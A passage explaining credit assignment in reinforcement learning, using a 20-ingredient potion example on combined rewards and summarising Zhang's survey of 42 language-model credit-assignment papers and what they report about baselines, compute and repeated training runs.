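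In a variation on the potion example, the agent has 20 ingredients and decides in a single action which of them to put in the potion. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible recipes is perfect. The first reward is 1/20 for each ingredient that the agent correctly includes or leaves out. The second reward brings the total to 1, or to 2 if the recipe is perfect.

An agent that receives the two rewards separately can change one ingredient at a time and find the recipe in 21 attempts. If it receives only their total, it gets 1 for every wrong recipe, so it has to guess and needs about 500,000 attempts on average. The first reward gives information about recipes the agent has never tried, but the second cancels that information in the total. Here C is about a million, so the guarantee for outcome rewards is of little use.

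This is consistent with the theorem about recorded data. Records that covered every recipe would include the perfect one, and its total of 2 would identify it. Finer credit helps when the agent has to find the good choice itself and step rewards can guide the search.

This is a reason to collect feedback on individual steps, but not to redistribute an outcome reward. RUDDER and hindsight weighting start from the rewards the agent receives. If the agent receives only the total, these methods can't recover information missing from the total.

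### What language-model papers report

For language models, the practical question is whether to use computing power for finer credit or for more attempts with one score each. Zhang checked 42 papers on credit assignment for information that could help answer it.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched comparison with a method that scores whole attempts | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit component | 39 |
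| The same model, data and budget for the methods compared | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| The extra cost of the credit method, in numbers | 21, plus 2 with an indirect measure |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most of the papers therefore test whether their credit component helps within their own system. Fewer than half fully match the model, data and budget across the methods they compare, which readers need to judge whether the component is worth the compute it uses. Twelve papers describe that compute only in words, and 6 don't mention it.

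The lack of repeated training is just as serious, because two runs of the same method can produce different results. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents. Another seven papers repeated only the evaluation, which shows how much a trained model's score varies but not how much results vary between training runs. Zhang did not choose the 42 papers at random, so the shares may differ in the wider literature. The counts also describe what papers report, and a method may work well even if its paper omits these details.

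Reducing the work in one part of training may not reduce the total. CARL, one of the methods in the survey, updates the model only at steps where its choice of action was uncertain. It matched the results of full training with 72% fewer gradient updates, but Zhang points out that this doesn't mean it needed 72% fewer attempts.

Zhang found no paper that systematically compares more attempts using crude credit with fewer attempts using fine credit, given the same total resources. A fair test would keep the model, data, optimizer, task and budget fixed and change only the credit method. Zhang expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as tasks get longer. The Planned Catch results suggest varying noise as well as length, because the plain actor-critic won at nearly every delay when noise was low.
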